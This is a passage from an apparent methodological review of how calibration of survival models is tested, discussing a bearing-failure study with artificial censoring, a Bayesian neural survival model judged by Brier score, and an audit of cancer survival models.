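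This reconstruction may be wrong, because the paper does not explain how the test handles censored patients. But under any reconstruction, a test that gives nearly the same p-value to every network can't support the abstract's claim that the dropout network has "C-calibrated uncertainty estimates" on MIMIC-IV, or the conclusion's claim that dropout matched variational inference on this test.

### Ball bearings with artificial censoring

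In *RULSurv*, which used five bearings at each of three loads, Lillelund and colleagues predicted the onset of damage, not the final breakdown. A detection algorithm placed the onset, on average, 43% of the recording's length before its end at the highest load and 57% at the lowest. The algorithm used the known end of life to set its threshold, so the study checked its intervals against computed labels, not breakdowns. The five onsets came after 36 to 89 minutes at the highest load and after 69 to 1,014 minutes at the lowest.

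Every bearing had failed, so the team added censoring by picking 25%, 50% or 75% of the rows at random and replacing the failure time in each with a random earlier time. It then ran five-fold cross-validation on 635, 1,586 and 4,930 rows. The Bayesian model was a Cox-type network with Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 25%. The table, from the paper's April 2025 version, gives the number of folds with a p-value above 0.05. The numbers of uncensored rows per fold are approximate, calculated from the row counts.

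| Load | Censored | Uncensored rows per test fold | Bayesian network, coverage calibration | Bayesian network, D-calibration | Random survival forest, D-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 95 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| High | 50% | 64 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| High | 75% | 32 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium | 25% | 238 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Medium | 50% | 159 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
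| Medium | 75% | 79 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Low | 25% | 740 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Low | 50% | 493 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Low | 75% | 247 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

According to the paper's text, the Bayesian network passed D-calibration in four of five folds at high load, but the table lists three, five and four. The figure in the text may be the average of those three counts.

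Lillelund and colleagues describe folds with matching failure times and censoring levels, but they do not mention keeping each bearing's rows together. If each bearing's rows were split between the training and test data, the network was tested only on bearings it had been trained on. Some test rows would also have been nearly identical to training rows, because the rows are rolling averages over neighbouring recordings. The five passes out of five at 25% censoring would then show only that the intervals suit more rows from the same five bearings.

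Another experiment in the paper did hold out whole bearings. The team trained a random survival forest on four of the five bearings at each load and predicted the life of the fifth from a single reading at the start of its recording. This worked fairly well at high load. At the two lighter loads, the error exceeded the bearing's remaining life for four of the ten bearings, and for one it was more than nine times that life. In the team's tests, the Bayesian network also could not reliably predict a held-out bearing's life from one early reading. The study does not report coverage for the held-out bearings, and five per load would have been too few to measure it.

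### Why did the passes go up for one test and down for the other?

The forest's D-calibration passes at low load rose from none to five as censoring increased, but its error also grew, from 105 minutes at 25% censoring to 111 at 50% and 136 at 75%. Lillelund and colleagues could measure this error against the true failure times of all the test rows because the censoring was artificial. One would expect more passes with heavier censoring, because the test fills in censored outcomes from the model itself and fewer observed failures remain to show miscalibration.

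The Bayesian network's coverage passes fell instead, which neither of those effects can explain, since both make rejections rarer. The artificial censoring may have caused the fall by damaging the model. *Position* defines censoring as random when the units censored at a given time are representative of the units still at risk. The scheme in *RULSurv* does not meet this definition. Ordinary removals mostly catch long-lived units, but here a row due to fail after 10 minutes was as likely to be censored as one due to fail after 1,000. Too many early failures therefore go unrecorded, and a model that assumes random censoring will predict failures too late.

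A simple case shows how much this could matter. If failure times were exponential and the model had no useful predictors, a very large sample would give these results.

| Rows censored | Predicted median life compared with the true median | True coverage of 50% intervals | True coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% too long | 48% | 89% |
| 75% | 140% too long | 39% | 83% |

The predicted lives become badly wrong, but the central intervals lose little coverage at first. At 50% censoring, the loss is far too small to make a model fail in all five folds, even with 493 uncensored rows in each. Vibration readings that predict the failure time well would reduce the bias further. So the censoring scheme probably harmed the predictions at 75%, but it doesn't explain the failures at 50% if the team was checking intervals for the failure time. Narrow bands around the survival curve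 would lose more coverage from the same shift.

The network's errors also make a sudden loss of coverage hard to believe. When censoring rose from 25% to 50%, its average error against the true failure times rose by about 1%, from 49.2 to 49.7 minutes at medium load and from 139.8 to 141.0 minutes at low load. Yet its coverage passes fell from five to two at medium load and from five to none at low load.

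That leaves the test itself as the likelier cause. In both studies the results got worse as censoring rose, which suggests that the test miscounts censored units, for example by treating too many of them as covered. Neither paper describes how censored units were counted. The two studies can't both have used the calculation with fractions and 8 degrees of freedom, though, because it never gives a p-value below 0.05 and so could not have produced the failures in the bearing data.

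Lillelund and colleagues knew the true failure time of every row they had censored, and they used those times to measure prediction errors. They could also have counted how many of the true times fell inside the intervals, which would show whether the network or the test had failed.

### A Bayesian model judged by its Brier score

Later papers on Bayesian survival models sometimes use "calibration" to mean something other than coverage. In *NeuralSurv*, Monod, Micheli and Bhatt (2025) introduced a Bayesian neural network for small data sets and reported better calibration than earlier deep-learning models. In their main experiments, they measured calibration with the integrated Brier score, which also reflects discrimination.

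They cut eight data sets to 125 observations each and used five-fold cross-validation, training on 100 observations and testing on 25. Their model had the best Brier score of the deep-learning models on seven of the eight data sets. On METABRIC it scored 0.212, against 0.243 for the next best model (lower is better). This is good evidence that its average predicted curves were more accurate, but it is not evidence about the credible intervals, because the Brier score uses one predicted probability per patient and ignores the width of the band around it. Twenty-five test patients, some of them censored, would also be too few for a useful coverage check.

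Monod and colleagues also simulated patients with known survival curves, using training sets of 25 to 150 and about 54% censoring. Their 90% bands narrowed as the training set grew. They present this as a sign of well-calibrated uncertainty, but bands narrow with more data whether or not they contain the true curve. The model's variational inference can make the bands too narrow, and Monod and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may misjudge the joint uncertainty about the parameters. Repeating the simulation many times and counting how often the bands contain the true curve would test their calibration directly.

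### An audit of cancer survival models

*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (Ghawami, April 2026) is the largest recent check of calibration in this area, but it covers non-Bayesian models and does not test intervals. Ghawami audited neural networks that predict cancer survival from microscope images of tumours combined with genetic data. The audit applied 1-calibration, a version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test weighted for censoring, at the median time of death in each test fold.

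In the first part of the audit, Ghawami trained three models on 1,004 breast cancer patients, of whom 149 had died and the other 85% were censored. Of the 15 tests (three models in five folds), 12 rejected the model after a correction that limits the expected share of false rejections to 5%. The second part covered 11 model designs on five types of cancer, using published risk scores. These scores only rank patients, so Ghawami built survival curves from them under an assumption that may not hold for neural networks. Some of the errors in this part could come from that reconstruction. Over both parts, 166 of 290 tests rejected the model.

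With 15 to 37 deaths per fold, Ghawami found that the test rejected a correct model 17% to 21% of the time instead of 5%. At a rate of 20%, about 58 of the 290 tests would reject even if every model were right, so the 166 rejections are still far too many. The 290 results aren't independent, because the 11 designs were tested on the same patients. For uterine cancer only 5 of 55 tests rejected, but each fold had only about 15 deaths, so the low count may reflect the test's low power more than the models' calibration.

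Some of the models that failed ranked patients very well. One had a concordance of 0.817 on brain tumours but failed in all five folds. On the breast cancer data, two of the three models overestimated the risk for patients in the middle of the range. A two-parameter correction, fitted on the other folds, cut their failures from five folds each to one fold for one model and two for the other, without changing the ranking.

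As a control, Ghawami also shuffled one model's predictions among the patients, so that each patient had someone else's curve. The shuffled predictions failed 1-calibration (p = 0.0001) but passed D-calibration (p = 0.80). Ghawami attributes the pass to the coarse curves, which have only four or five distinct probabilities, and left D-calibration out of the audit. The heavy censoring probably contributed too. The same control would be an easy way to check whether the coverage test's near-constant p-values depend on the model at all.

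### How often do researchers report calibration?

Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers and found that 11 (12%) used a calibration measure. Nine used D-calibration, two used a measure of the average calibration error, and one used 1-calibration, with one paper counted in two of these groups. Harrell's concordance index, the usual ranking measure, appeared in 62 papers. The review's list of measures does not include coverage calibration. The sample leans towards machine learning, as the reviewers point out, and may not represent traditional biostatistics.

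Publications on image-based cancer models report calibration even less often. Ghawami names five leading models whose publications give only the concordance index, and cites a systematic review of 48 studies that combined tumour images with genetic or similar data. None of the 48 reported a formal calibration check.
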